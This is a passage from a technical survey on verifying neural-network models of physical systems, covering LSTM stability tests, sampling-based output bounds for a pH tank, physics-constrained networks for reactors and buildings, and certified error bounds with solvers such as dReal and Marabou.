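De Carli's group tried the condition on measurements from a real oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. The oven has 7 inputs and 12 temperature sensors, and the group ran 12 experiments of 2 to 7.5 hours each. During training they penalised networks that violated the condition, and kept only those that satisfied it. In the one experiment held back for testing, the stable LSTM had the best median accuracy across the sensors, ahead of LSTMs trained in the ordinary way and a physics-based model with 74 parameters. The group suggests that promoting stability helps the network generalise. That may be right, but one test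 experiment is little evidence. The comparison also favoured the stable networks, because the researchers chose the layer sizes and learning rate for them and reused those settings for the ordinary ones.

In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) made the δISS test of Terzi's group less strict without changing the network. The original test uses 1 as the largest possible hidden state when computing the largest value of each gate. But the limits on the gates also limit the cell state, which can't exceed about 2.6 in Terzi's network. Multiplying the tanh of that limit by the largest output-gate value gives a hidden state of at most 0.60. Using 0.60 instead of 1 lowers the limits on the gates, which lowers the limit on the hidden state again, and so on. Twenty rounds of this reduced the number that must be below 1 by 32% on average for 20 LSTMs with random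 weights, and all of them passed. The reduction was much smaller for an LSTM trained on a two-tank water system.

Yoshihara and colleagues also compute an upper limit on the recovery time, which is how long the output takes to return to within a chosen distance of its normal course after a faulty input ends. The limit depends only on the weights. On the two-tank system, training for a shorter recovery time made the predictions less accurate.

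The latest approach changes the network so that it needs no test. De Carli and Previtali's 2026 paper studies the chaos-free network, whose update for one layer is

h⁺ = f·tanh(h) + i·tanh(W_c u + b_c).

The candidate no longer depends on the hidden state, and the network is ISS for any weights. It isn't always δISS, because the gates f and i still depend on h. The researchers therefore removed h from the gates as well and called the result the decoupled-gate network. Two runs of one layer with the same input now have the same gates, so subtracting their updates leaves only f times the difference between their tanh(h) values. This is at most f_max times the previous difference in h, and f_max is below 1 for any finite weights, so the difference must shrink at every step.

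A single layer of this kind can represent fewer kinds of behaviour, but when layers are stacked, each layer's gates depend on the state of the layer before. De Carli and colleagues tested the design on benchmarks that included the pH tank and report that it models systems as well as standard networks do. The network's stability does not show that it matches the plant, because a decoupled-gate network with all its weights at zero is also δISS but always predicts the same pH.

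### Sampling the outputs

To find a narrower range for the tank network's output, Bonassi, Terzi and their co-workers used the scenario approach. They chose a largest input size ρ and proceeded as follows:

1. Draw a starting state, with each of its ten numbers between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. Draw an input sequence of 2,000 steps, about five and a half hours. The alkaline flow stays at one level for a random time between 300 and 2,000 seconds, then jumps to a new level drawn evenly between −ρ and ρ.
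3. Run the network and record the largest absolute value that its output reaches.
4. Repeat this N times and take the largest of the N recorded values as the radius R.

They wanted a confidence of 1 − β, with β = 10⁻⁶, that a new random run would exceed R with probability at most ε = 0.01. By the theorem behind the scenario approach (formula in the first section), they needed 2,964 runs.

With a single radius, a shorter argument gives a smaller number. Let L be the level that a random run exceeds with probability exactly ε. (Such a level exists if the largest output varies continuously from run to run.) The radius R is too small only if it falls below L, and this happens only if all N runs stay below L. The probability of that is (1 − ε)ᴺ. So the exact requirement is

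(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

For the same ε and β, N must be at least ln(1/β)/ln(1/(1 − ε)) = 13.816/0.01005, which rounds up to 1,375. The general formula gives more than twice as many because it is a simplified bound that also covers problems with many fitted quantities. Applying the exact condition to the 2,964 runs shows, at the same confidence, that a new run exceeds R with probability below 0.47% rather than 1%.

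The probability applies to a whole run. With ε = 0.01, up to one run in a hundred may leave the range at some moment, and the theorem doesn't limit how far outside it goes. For an LSTM, the weights in C do limit that distance, though the limit may be wide.

The shorter argument doesn't use stability. It works for any number that an engineer can record from independent random runs, including runs of an unstable network. Bonassi's survey nevertheless requires ISS, which ensures that the reachable set is bounded. Stability is also a reason to expect that the network will behave the same way after the 2,000 steps end, which the samples alone don't show.

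### Same range, wrong pH

The trained network scored a fit of 98% on the validation data once the effect of its wrong starting state had died out. This means the prediction error was about 2% of the size of the output, with both measured as the square root of a sum of squares. The researchers then computed the radius for both the network and the simulator, using ten values of ρ from 0.1 to 1. The network stayed in almost the same region as the simulator, with a radius of about 1 in the rescaled units.

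Matching radii are better evidence than a safe range alone. A network that always returned the average pH would pass the safety check, but its radius of 0 would not match the simulator's. But a network that returned the correct output with its sign reversed would predict a fall in pH whenever the pH rose, and it would still pass both tests because its radius would equal the simulator's.

The 98% fit rules out such a network for the validation sequence, but it is only an average over one recording. Terzi's seven-cell network had a fit of 96.5% (by a slightly different formula), yet when a controller used it to hold the tank near pH 8, the estimated output settled at a visibly different value from the plant's. The definition of safety verification requires the outputs to agree throughout the input class, and neither the fit nor the radius shows that they do.

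The input class is also narrow. In every sampled sequence, the alkaline flow stays constant for at least 300 seconds, or 30 steps. The predictive controller that Terzi's team built for the tank can change the flow at every step. Sequences that change this often have probability zero under the sampling scheme, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Bonassi and his co-workers say that the sampled inputs should match the way the plant is operated, so an engineer using that controller would have to draw a new sample from the sequences it produces. The training data came from random step changes of the same general type, so the test gives little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar kinds of input.

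Even some allowed sequences are very unlikely. A run contains about 17 levels on average, and the chance that 17 levels all fall in the top tenth of the range is one in 10¹⁷. Yet an operator might well keep the alkaline flow high for a whole shift to deal with extra acid.

The network also can't account for extra acid, because its only input is the alkaline flow. According to the tank's equations, a 5% increase in the acid flow lowers the settled pH from 7.0 to about 6.7 if nothing else changes. The network receives the same input and still predicts 7.0. To cover this case, the input class would have to include the acid and buffer flows, and the network would need either measurements of them or a margin large enough to allow for their effect.

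### Bounding the mismatch itself

The same sampling argument can bound the difference between the plant's output and the network's, which is the quantity in the definition. In each run, the engineer feeds one input sequence to both and records the largest difference between their outputs, rather than the network's largest output. After 1,375 independent runs, the engineer can again be 99.9999% confident that a new run has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the largest recorded difference. This test would detect both the constant network and the one with the reversed sign.

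Terzi's team proposed this in 2019, using the general formula for the number of runs. They wanted to use the bound as a margin in a controller that allows for the network's errors, because their proof of the controller's stability assumes that the network matches the plant exactly. They only sketched the method and did not report a numerical test, so the bound follows from the theorem but has not yet been measured for this tank. Measuring it would have taken little extra work, since Bonassi and his co-workers had already run both the network and the simulator for all ten input sizes. If both received the same sequences, Bonassi's team only needed to subtract one output from the other.

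The network's state at the beginning of a run is a guess, so the largest difference found in a test might only measure how bad the guess was. The engineer can discard the first part of each run, and use δISS to help decide how much. If the gap between two runs of the network shrinks by 5% per step, it falls to 1% of its first value after about 90 steps, or 15 minutes. The engineer would then have a bound for the rest of the run.

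The runs take much longer on a physical tank. At 20,000 seconds each, 1,375 runs take 318 days, and the 2,964 runs required by the general formula take almost two years. A weaker guarantee, with ε = 10% and β = 1%, is more practical because the exact condition then requires only 44 runs, or about ten days. If the engineer uses a simulator instead, the runs take little time, but the engineer has to add the simulator's own error to the bound, as with ERA5 for the weather models.

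Such tests can't practically give a guarantee without probabilities, even if both the plant and the network are δISS. With δISS, a small change in the input sequence can change each output only by a limited amount, so an error measured on one sequence also limits the error on similar ones. Enough tests would therefore cover the whole class, but with only ten possible levels for each of 17 periods, there are 10¹⁷ sequences to test, even before the engineer varies how long each level lasts. A bound for every input therefore has to come from a proof that uses the plant's equations (see "Known differential equations: proving an error bound everywhere").

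## Reactors and buildings: physical laws built into the network

An engineer can test a network after training, as with the pH tank, or design it so that no choice of weights can break a given physical rule. An LSTM's hidden states, for example, stay within fixed limits whatever its weights are. Engineers can build facts about the plant into a network in the same way, such as that each ingredient makes up between 0% and 100% of a mixture.

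*Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems* (Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to add physics to a learned model. Engineers can build it into the network's structure or into the loss function, the number that training tries to reduce. In the second case, the loss function includes a penalty for breaking a physical rule as well as the usual prediction error.

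### Two reactors and a separator

Bonassi and colleagues used both methods on a simulated chemical plant. In two reactors, a liquid A turns into a product B and a side-product C. The mixture flows from the first reactor to the second and then into a separator, which returns part of its output to the first reactor. The plant's six inputs are the heat supplied to each of the three vessels, the flow of fresh A into each reactor, and the return flow. The 12 numbers that make up its state are the level, the temperature and the concentrations of A and B in each vessel. The concentration of C is the remainder, because the three concentrations add up to 1.

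The researchers gave the model three pieces of knowledge:

- The layout of the plant. Each vessel has its own LSTM with ten units, which receives only that vessel's inputs and the predictions for the vessel that feeds it. Heat supplied to the second reactor can therefore affect the prediction for the first reactor only by way of the separator, as in the plant.
- The range of a concentration. The outputs for A and B pass through the sigmoid function σ, which also keeps the LSTM's gates between 0 and 1.
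- The limit on the sum. If the predicted concentrations of A and B in a vessel add up to more than 1, the loss increases by 0.05 times the excess.

They ran the simulator with inputs that jumped between several levels and recorded sequences of 1,000 steps, each lasting 100 seconds. They used 100 sequences for training, 36 for validation and one for the final test. For comparison, they trained an ordinary "black-box" LSTM with three layers of ten units on the same data. A fit of 100% means a perfect prediction, and 0% means errors as large as the output's deviations from its average.

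| Output | Black-box fit (%) | Physics-based fit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Level, reactor 1 | 75.2 | 93.9 |
| Temperature, reactor 1 | 31.6 | 69.9 |
| Level, reactor 2 | 67.7 | 95.2 |
| Level, separator | 89.0 | 85.3 |
| Temperature, separator | 41.4 | 67.6 |
| Average of all 12 outputs | 62.5 | 82.7 |

The physics-based network did better on every output except the separator's level. The gain is large, but a single test sequence is little evidence, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. The comparison may also have been uneven, because a layered LSTM normally computes its outputs from its last layer alone. The black-box network would then have had to produce 12 outputs from ten hidden states, while the linked networks had 30.

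In *Physics-informed Neural Network Modelling and Predictive Control of District Heating Systems*, Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini (2023) also copied a plant's layout, linking recurrent networks in the pattern of a heating network's pipes. In simulation, their model trained faster than standard recurrent networks and was more accurate.

### What the penalty leaves possible

In the three-vessel model, the constraints imposed by the layout and the sigmoid hold for every input and every set of weights. The penalty gives no such guarantee, so the network can still predict concentrations of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for B, which leaves −0.2 for C. This prediction adds only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the penalty during training, and the penalty no longer applies after training.

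Later changes to the weights can also undo the effect of a penalty. In 2020, Daw and co-workers built a model of lake temperature whose structure ensures that water density rises with depth. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), this rule still held when the team randomly switched off parts of the network, a common way to estimate uncertainty, but networks trained with a penalty violated it.

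An engineer can turn a penalty into a guarantee by also testing the weights, as De Carli and colleagues did for stability. A similar test exists for the sum of two concentrations. Let p and q be the numbers that enter the two sigmoids. Since 1 − σ(q) = σ(−q), the sum σ(p) + σ(q) is at most 1 exactly when p + q is at most 0. Both p and q are weighted sums of the ten hidden states plus a bias, and every hidden state lies between −1 and 1. So p + q can never exceed

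b + |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₁₀|,

where b is the sum of the two biases and vᵢ is the sum of the two weights on hidden state i. If this number is 0 or less, the predicted concentrations of A and B never add up to more than 1, for any input. The test is sound but conservative, because the hidden states may never reach the extreme values that it allows for.

It is simpler to change the output so that it needs no test. The network can produce three unrestricted numbers, p, q and r, one for each substance, and pass them through the softmax function:

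x_A = eᵖ/(eᵖ + e^q + eʳ), x_B = e^q/(eᵖ + e^q + eʳ), x_C = eʳ/(eᵖ + e^q + eʳ).

All three concentrations are positive, and they add up to exactly 1 because the three numerators add up to the denominator. For example, if p, q and r are 2, 1 and 0, the concentrations are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Machine Learning for Chemistry Reduction in N2-H2 Low-Temperature Plasmas* (2024) uses softmax this way to make the predicted shares of the substances in a plasma add up to 100%.

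### Balancing atoms and energy

Softmax works for shares of a whole, but many conservation laws have a different form. For these, an engineer can let the network make any prediction and then move it to the nearest point that satisfies the law, which is called projection. If three concentrations must sum to 1 and the network predicts 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.3 too high, so projection subtracts 0.1 from each, giving 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This corrects the sum but can make a concentration negative, as when 0.7, 0.6 and 0 become 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1.

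*Picard-KKT-hPINN* (Lastrucci, Gromotka and colleagues, 2025) uses projection in a model of a methanol reactor. Carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen atoms must each leave the reactor at the rate they enter, which gives four linear equations for the outgoing flows. The energy balance is harder because it multiplies each outgoing flow by a nonlinear function of the outgoing temperature. The researchers therefore fix the temperature at the value the network predicts, which makes the energy equation linear in the flows, and adjust the flows to satisfy all five equations.

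An ordinary network trained on all 20,000 simulated examples had an R² of 0.97 (1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average), but its predictions still violated the balances. The projected network satisfied them to within 0.001% and had an R² of 0.98. The constraints improved accuracy more when data were scarce. With 35% of the examples, the projected network had an R² of about 0.75, while the ordinary network's was negative.

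The method holds the temperature fixed, so if the network predicts the wrong temperature, the method adjusts the flows until they balance at that wrong temperature.

### When heating does not warm the room

Physical knowledge can also be about the direction of an effect. Heating makes a room warmer, but a network trained on recordings from a building may not learn this. People heat buildings in cold weather, so the data contain almost no heating in summer. The thermostat also adjusts the heating to the conditions, which makes the effect of the heating hard to separate from the effect of the conditions. Suppose a thermostat kept a room at exactly 21 °C all year. A network that always returned 21 °C would have no error on the recordings, but it would predict 21 °C even for a January day with the heating off.

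Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, found this failure in practice. They trained an LSTM on more than three years of data from an apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland, to predict a bedroom's temperature three days ahead in 15-minute steps. The LSTM fitted the training data well, but in one comparison it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on.

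Their alternative, the physically consistent neural network (PCNN), does not pass the heating power to the LSTM at all. The LSTM receives the sunlight, the time and a running estimate of its own, and returns a temperature change f. A short formula then adds the other effects:

T⁺ = T + f + a·u − b(T − T_out) − c(T − T_next).

Here T is the room's temperature, T⁺ its temperature one step later, u the heating power, T_out the outdoor temperature and T_next the temperature of the adjoining room. For cooling, u is negative and a different constant replaces a. Training sets the constants and the LSTM's weights together.

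To see why the sign of the response is fixed, run the model twice with the same inputs, except for one extra unit of heating in a single step of the second run. The change f is the same in both runs, because it doesn't depend on the heating or on T. After one step, the second room is warmer by a. At every later step, a fraction b + c of the difference leaks away, so after j steps the second room is warmer by

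a(1 − b − c)ʲ⁻¹.

If a, b and c are positive and b + c is below 1, this number is positive at every step. The researchers used rules of thumb to choose the starting values for training. They assumed that full heating raises the temperature by 1 °C in two hours, or 0.125 °C per step. They also assumed that a room 25 °C warmer than its surroundings loses 1.5 °C in six hours, which makes b and c about 0.0025 each. With these values, 15 minutes of full heating makes the room 0.125 °C warmer at first and still 0.08 °C warmer a day later.

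This is a certificate over an infinite class of inputs. It covers every heating schedule, including heating in July, and every sequence of weather, and the engineer only has to check a few constants. It doesn't cover the effect of sunlight, which goes through the LSTM, so the model could still predict that more sun cools the room.

### Accuracy gained and lost

The PCNN's squared error was two and a half times the LSTM's on the training data but 18% lower on the validation data, averaged over only three training runs of each model. Di Natale and colleagues also compared the PCNN with a simple physics-based model. The PCNN's average error was larger one hour ahead (0.31 °C against 0.19 °C) but much smaller three days ahead (0.88 °C against 1.48 °C).

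*Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) extended the model to all three main rooms of the apartment and kept the constants positive by computing each as an exponential. Over three days, the average error was between 1.17 and 1.25 °C for three versions of the PCNN, 1.27 °C for an LSTM and 1.79 °C for a linear physics-based model. The constraint did not reduce accuracy here, though the PCNNs were only slightly more accurate than the LSTM.

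They also trained a network with a penalty, given a weight of 100, that increased the loss whenever more heating or warmer weather lowered the predicted temperature. Its average error was 1.37 °C. Its wrong-sign responses were smaller than the ordinary LSTM's but just as common. Heating and cooling hardly changed the predictions of either network. The researchers suspect that both had learned how the room behaves under its usual controller, which reacts to the weather in much the same way every time.

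For an office in Syracuse, New York, Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network with only positive weights between the heating power and the predicted temperature, so that more power can never lower the prediction. It was slightly less accurate than an LSTM in a two-week example, with an average error of 0.41 °C against 0.38 °C. The researchers then varied the power from 4 kW of cooling to 4 kW of heating and added up every response in the wrong direction. The constrained networks had none, whatever the amount of training data, while the LSTMs' total grew as the training data increased from 7 to 300 days.

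### Correct sign, wrong size

A model can obey all these laws and still predict the plant's behavior badly. A model of the methanol reactor that predicted no reaction, with the gases leaving exactly as they entered, would satisfy all four atom balances. The largest possible error in a concentration is close to 1 with or without the softmax, so the constraint gives no useful worst-case error bound.

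In a building, the size of the response matters as much as its sign. If the constant a is half its true value, a planner set to warm a room by 2 °C applies twice the necessary heating, and the room warms by 4 °C. Wang (2026), in *ThermoForce*, measured such errors by running a building simulator in pairs, with the same weather but thermostat settings 1 to 3 °C apart. The difference between the two runs is the true effect of the change. In a Chicago winter climate, a conventional physics-based model fitted to recordings forecast the temperature best of the models compared, but its typical error in the effect of a thermostat change was 1.36 °C. For cooling in Phoenix, the same kind of model predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 1% of the time.

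Wang's own model combines a general forecasting network with a small component whose response to heating or cooling always has the correct sign. Its typical error in predicting the effect of a thermostat change was lower, at 0.75 °C for heating and 0.25 °C for cooling, but 0.75 °C is large for such small changes. It still predicted the wrong direction 15% of the time for heating and 5% for cooling, because the sign is guaranteed only when one run has at least as much heating as the other at every step. Raising a thermostat for an afternoon adds heating at first and reduces it later, while the room is still warm. The sign of the combined effect depends on the sizes of the two responses and how quickly they fade.

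The guarantee also does not cover influences that the model leaves out. In the Syracuse office, the students moved out and the researchers replaced their body heat with heat lamps. The lamps gave off less heat than the model had been trained on, so it predicted temperatures that were too high, even though its response to heating always had the correct sign. A controller trained on the model kept cooling a room that did not need it, until the researchers retrained the model and the controller on newer data.

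A good model must obey the law only if the plant obeys it exactly. If an unnoticed fourth substance makes up 3% of a mixture, the true concentrations of A, B and C add up to 0.97. A softmax over these three substances makes their predicted concentrations add up to 1, so at least one prediction is off by 0.01 or more, however much training data is used.

Jiang and colleagues call the correct sign only a "minimal requirement" for using a model in control. A network whose predictions don't change with heating would pass their test, because it never responds in the wrong direction. They suggest measuring how much the real room warms or cools at several power levels and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

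## Known differential equations: proving an error bound everywhere

A building model can respond to heating in the right direction and still get the size of the response badly wrong. To limit the size of the error for every input, an engineer needs more complete knowledge of the plant, such as its full equation. Suppose that equation is ẋ = f(x), where x is the plant's state and ẋ its rate of change, and that a network N takes the same state and returns its own estimate of the rate. The goal is to prove that

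‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε

for every state x in a chosen region. The region is the input class, and ε is the worst-case error bound. The double bars stand for the size of the error, usually the largest error in any one variable.

Training data are unlimited here, because the engineer can calculate f(x) at any state. Tests at individual states still can't prove the bound. For example, let f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, and let

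N(x) = 0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5),

which is a network with one ReLU unit. Its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 0.5. The network is exact at 0, 0.5 and 1, so a test at those three points finds no error at all. Between them its output is too high, by as much as 0.0625 at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75.

Algebra is enough to prove the bound for this network. When x is at most 0.5, the error is 0.5x − x², which equals 0.0625 − (x − 0.25)² and so can't exceed 0.0625. The proof for the other half works the same way. For a network with several variables and hundreds of ReLU units, engineers need a program to find the proof.

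The method requires a network that takes the plant's own state as its input. The LSTM for the pH tank doesn't, so an engineer can't compare it with f this way.

### Training against counterexamples

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, alternate between two programs, a learner and a certifier. The learner fits a network to f at a sample of states. The certifier searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state where the error exceeds ε. If it finds one, the learner adds that state and some of its neighbours to the sample and trains again. If the certifier proves that there are none, the bound holds throughout the region. Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. They first devised it to generate software from templates, according to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025).

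The certifier is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Here the formula is "x lies in the region and ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε". Abate and colleagues chose the solver dReal because it accepts trigonometric and exponential functions as well as polynomials. dReal computes the range of each term over part of the region, discards that part if the ranges rule out a solution, and otherwise splits it into smaller pieces.

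With ε = 0.05, a solver could return x = 0.25 as a counterexample for the network above, and the learner would then train on that point too. With ε = 0.07 there is no counterexample, so the search ends with a proof.

### From an error bound to a safety proof

The first section described safety proofs for cars and drones that applied only to a network standing in for the real vehicle. A certified ε makes it possible to extend such a proof to the plant's equation. Abate and colleagues add a disturbance d to the network:

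ẋ = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The disturbance may take any value within the limit at any moment. The network combined with this disturbance is called a neural abstraction, and every trajectory of the plant inside the region is also a trajectory of the abstraction. To prove this, let d be the difference between the plant's rate of change and the network's, f(x) − N(x), at each moment along a plant trajectory. The certificate guarantees that d is never larger than ε, so d is an allowed disturbance. Adding it to N(x) gives f(x), so the abstraction can follow the same trajectory.

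If no trajectory of the abstraction reaches an unsafe state, therefore, no trajectory of the plant does either. The abstraction can reach an unsafe state even when the plant can't, so the method is sound but conservative. For example, a plant with ẋ = x² that starts at 0 stays there forever, and so does the example network on its own. With a constant disturbance of 0.0625, however, the network follows ẋ = 0.5x + 0.0625 and reaches 0.5 after about 3.2 units of time. If states from 0.5 upwards are unsafe, the abstraction can't be used to prove the plant safe beyond that time. The guarantee also covers a trajectory only while the trajectory stays inside the region.

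ReLU networks make the safety check easier. Each unit is either on or off, and while none switches, the network is a linear function. The region therefore divides into pieces with a linear equation in each. The network for a jet engine has 26 units, which allow 67 million on-off combinations, but only eight occur in the region. Abate and colleagues pass these pieces to SpaceEx, a program that encloses the reachable set of piecewise linear systems.

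They compared this procedure with Flow*, an established program that works directly on the plant's equation and approximates it with polynomials. The task for both was to prove that the plant avoids an unsafe region for between 1 and 2 units of time.

| Plant | State variables | ReLU units | Neural abstraction (s) | Flow* (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 26 | 215 | 1.3 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 219 | 62 |
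| Nested exponential | 2 | 28 | 308 | failed after 1,034 |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 49 | no result |
| Square-root system | 2 | 10 | 19 | no result |
| Cube-root system | 2 | 22 | 59 | no result |

Flow* was much faster on the first two plants, so an engineer who wants only a safety proof for such a plant has no reason to train a network. The abstraction was useful on the last three plants, where Flow* failed because it needs derivatives and the equations contain roots, whose slope becomes infinite at zero. The SMT solver compares the values of f and N and doesn't need the slope to be finite.

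Abate and colleagues also tested whether training places the linear pieces well. An older method divides the region into equal triangles and approximates f on each one with a flat surface through its values at the corners. On the jet engine, eight triangles gave an error bound of 1.33, while networks with about nine pieces gave 0.11 on average over ten training runs. Some of this difference may come from the formula for the triangles, which uses the strongest curvature anywhere in the region and can overstate the error. Training sometimes failed. Only half of the runs with the smallest network for the nested exponential reached a bound of 0.5 within five minutes.

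All six plants have at most three variables, and the networks are tiny. In the three slowest cases, the SMT solver took more than 80% of the total time. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) identifies the same bottleneck in related proofs. Gradient descent scales well to more dimensions, but SMT solving with nonlinear equations generally doesn't. That paper suggests using programs designed to verify neural networks instead. Another option is to change the network. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) tries networks with constant pieces and with curved ones, which trade accuracy against ease of analysis.

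### Boxes and tangents

Network verifiers are fast at questions about linear limits on a network's input and output, but f is usually not linear. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, therefore replace f with linear limits before they call the verifier. They cover the region with boxes and proceed as follows in each box:

1. Take the tangent to f at the box's centre c, which is f(c) + J(x − c), where J contains the slopes of f at c. This is a first-order Taylor model.
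2. Calculate limits R_min and R_max on the remainder, which is the difference between f and the tangent anywhere in the box.
3. Ask the verifier whether any x in the box satisfies f(c) + J(x − c) + R_max − N(x) ≥ ε or N(x) − f(c) − J(x − c) − R_min ≥ ε.
4. If there is no such x, the bound holds in this box. If the verifier returns an x, calculate the true error there. When it exceeds ε, x is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the limits on the remainder were too loose, so split the box in two and start again with each half.

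When there are several outputs, they run the third step separately for each. They split a box without calling the verifier if R_max − R_min is larger than ε. The verifier is Marabou, which extends a standard algorithm for linear optimisation to ReLU networks.

The function f(x) = x² gives an example that can be worked by hand. If the whole interval from 0 to 1 is one box, the centre is 0.5 and the tangent there is x − 0.25. The remainder is (x − 0.5)², which lies between 0 and 0.25, so x² lies between the lines x − 0.25 and x. The largest gap between the network's output and either line is 0.25. It occurs at x = 0, where the output is 0 and the lower line is at −0.25, and at x = 0.5, where the output is 0.25 and the upper line is at 0.5. One box therefore certifies an error bound of 0.25, which is four times the true worst error.

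We now split the interval at 0.5. In the left half, the tangent at 0.25 is 0.5x − 0.0625, and the remainder lies between 0 and 0.0625, so x² lies between 0.5x − 0.0625 and 0.5x. The network's output there is exactly 0.5x, so it can't differ from x² by more than 0.0625. In the right half, x² lies between 1.5x − 0.5625 and 1.5x − 0.5, and the network's output is 1.5x − 0.5. The bound is again 0.0625, which is the network's true worst error, so two boxes are enough to certify it exactly.

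Halving the width of the box divided the remainder by four, because the remainder grows with the square of the distance from the centre. The calculation also uses the fact that x² curves upwards and so never falls below its tangent. An engineer who knew the size of the second derivative but not its sign would have to allow for a remainder of either sign, and could then certify a bound of only 0.5 with one box and 0.125 with two.

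If the engineer asks for ε = 0.05, the method detects that this network cannot meet the bound. The remainder in each half can be as large as 0.0625, which is more than 0.05, so the program splits both halves again without calling the verifier. In the box from 0 to 0.25, the verifier can then return x = 0.25 as a counterexample. It is genuine because the true error there is 0.0625, which is also more than 0.05.

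### Larger networks and a seven-dimensional system

Mathiesen and colleagues trained networks on about 200 million randomly drawn states for each system, with a loss function that included both the average error and the largest error in each batch. They compared their method with the one based on dReal. The first version of their paper includes results for small networks like those in the table above, and neither method was always faster on these. The dReal method took 0.017 seconds for the water tank, compared with 1 second for the new method, and 27 seconds for the jet engine, compared with 9 seconds for the new method.

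For networks with three layers of 64 units, dReal exceeded a one-hour limit on seven of nine plants, while the new method certified all nine in 3 to 193 seconds each. On the water tank, it was about 150 times faster than dReal in the first version of the paper and about 820 times faster in the revised version. The larger networks also allowed tighter bounds. For the jet engine, whose variables change at rates of up to 4 in the tested region, ε fell from 0.039 to 0.012.

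The largest plant in the revised version is a spacecraft orbiting the Earth, with five state variables and two control inputs, the strength and direction of its thrust. The new method certified the network in 94.51 seconds, while dReal again ran out of time after an hour. Because the thrust is part of the network's input, the bound covers every allowed thrust a planner might try, at every state in the region.

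This is the only seven-dimensional plant they tested, and its equations make it easier than a typical plant of that dimension. None of the rates of change depends on the spacecraft's angle around the Earth, and two of the five equations are linear. The program chooses splits separately for each output, starting with the variables in that output's nonlinear terms, so it can avoid many unnecessary splits.

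### Certifying a whole forecast

A bound on the rate of change applies to a single moment. Mathiesen and colleagues also certified a network that predicts 50 future states at once. The network converts the starting state into a longer list of numbers, multiplies the list by the same matrix at every step, and converts each result back. The matrix approximates a Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system by linear steps in a larger space.

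The plant has two variables, and its equations have an exact solution, so the researchers could compare the network with a formula for the true state at each of the 50 steps. They required an error of at most 0.1 at every step, for all starting states in a square. In the first version, the network's mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002, but the program still found starting states with errors above 0.1 and certified 97.2% of the square. In the revised version, the program certified 99.03% and found 29 counterexamples. These came from two starting states near a corner, each with errors above 0.1 at several steps. Mathiesen and colleagues note that training data often cover corners poorly.

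An SMT solver would have returned a single counterexample and no information about the rest of the square. The map of certified boxes is more useful because an engineer can rely on forecasts that start inside a box. But 99.03% is a share of the area, not a probability, so a planner could keep choosing starting states from the remaining 1%. This kind of certificate is also hard to extend to other plants, because few have equations with exact solutions.

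In another test, the researchers replaced the plant's equation with a network of 4.2 million weights that they had trained to predict the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. They then trained a network with 67,000 weights to imitate the large one, and proved that after one step the two never differ by more than 0.6 in any variable, where each variable ranges over an interval 60 wide. The proof took 89 hours and used 3.5 million boxes. It shows that the small network agrees with the large one, but not that either network agrees with the Lorenz equations.

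### Bounding the difference directly

An engineer can also treat f(x) − N(x) as one formula and compute bounds on its value. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Wu and colleagues used for their cars and drones, accepts such formulas. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The program replaces every nonlinear operation with a line above it and a line below it, then combines these lines from the output back to the input to get a linear bound on the whole formula in terms of x. Terms that depend on x in the same way can therefore cancel, which they can't do in simple bound propagation.

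The α in the name is a slope that the program can tune. When a ReLU unit's input z ranges from below zero to above it, the line αz is a lower bound on the unit's output for any α between 0 and 1. In the example network, z is x − 0.5. With one box and the two earlier lines around x², raising α from 0 to 0.5 tightens the certified error bound from 0.5 to 0.25.

When the limits are too loose, the program splits the box and tries again. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown". Li and colleagues write that it can in principle handle many of the problems that engineers now give to dReal, and much larger ones.

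*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a proof that needs no learned model of the plant. The method keeps the plant's equation, encloses it between linear bounds using the same Taylor models, and trains a network to act as a control barrier function. This function is nonnegative only in safe states, and from each state where it is nonnegative, the controller can choose an action that keeps it nonnegative. In one test, the method checked such a network in 1.66 seconds, while dReal took 635 seconds. An engineer who only needs to keep a known plant safe can use this method to avoid the error between f and N. A certified N is still useful if the engineer needs its speed or its simple linear pieces for other tasks.

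### The cost of more dimensions

The number of boxes is the main obstacle to certifying larger plants. Making the remainder 100 times smaller requires boxes that are ten times narrower. For a plant with one variable, that means ten times as many boxes, but for one with seven variables it can mean ten million times as many. Splitting boxes only where necessary reduces the number, often by a lot. Mathiesen and colleagues still expect the number to grow exponentially with the number of variables for plants whose variables all affect one another in strongly nonlinear ways.

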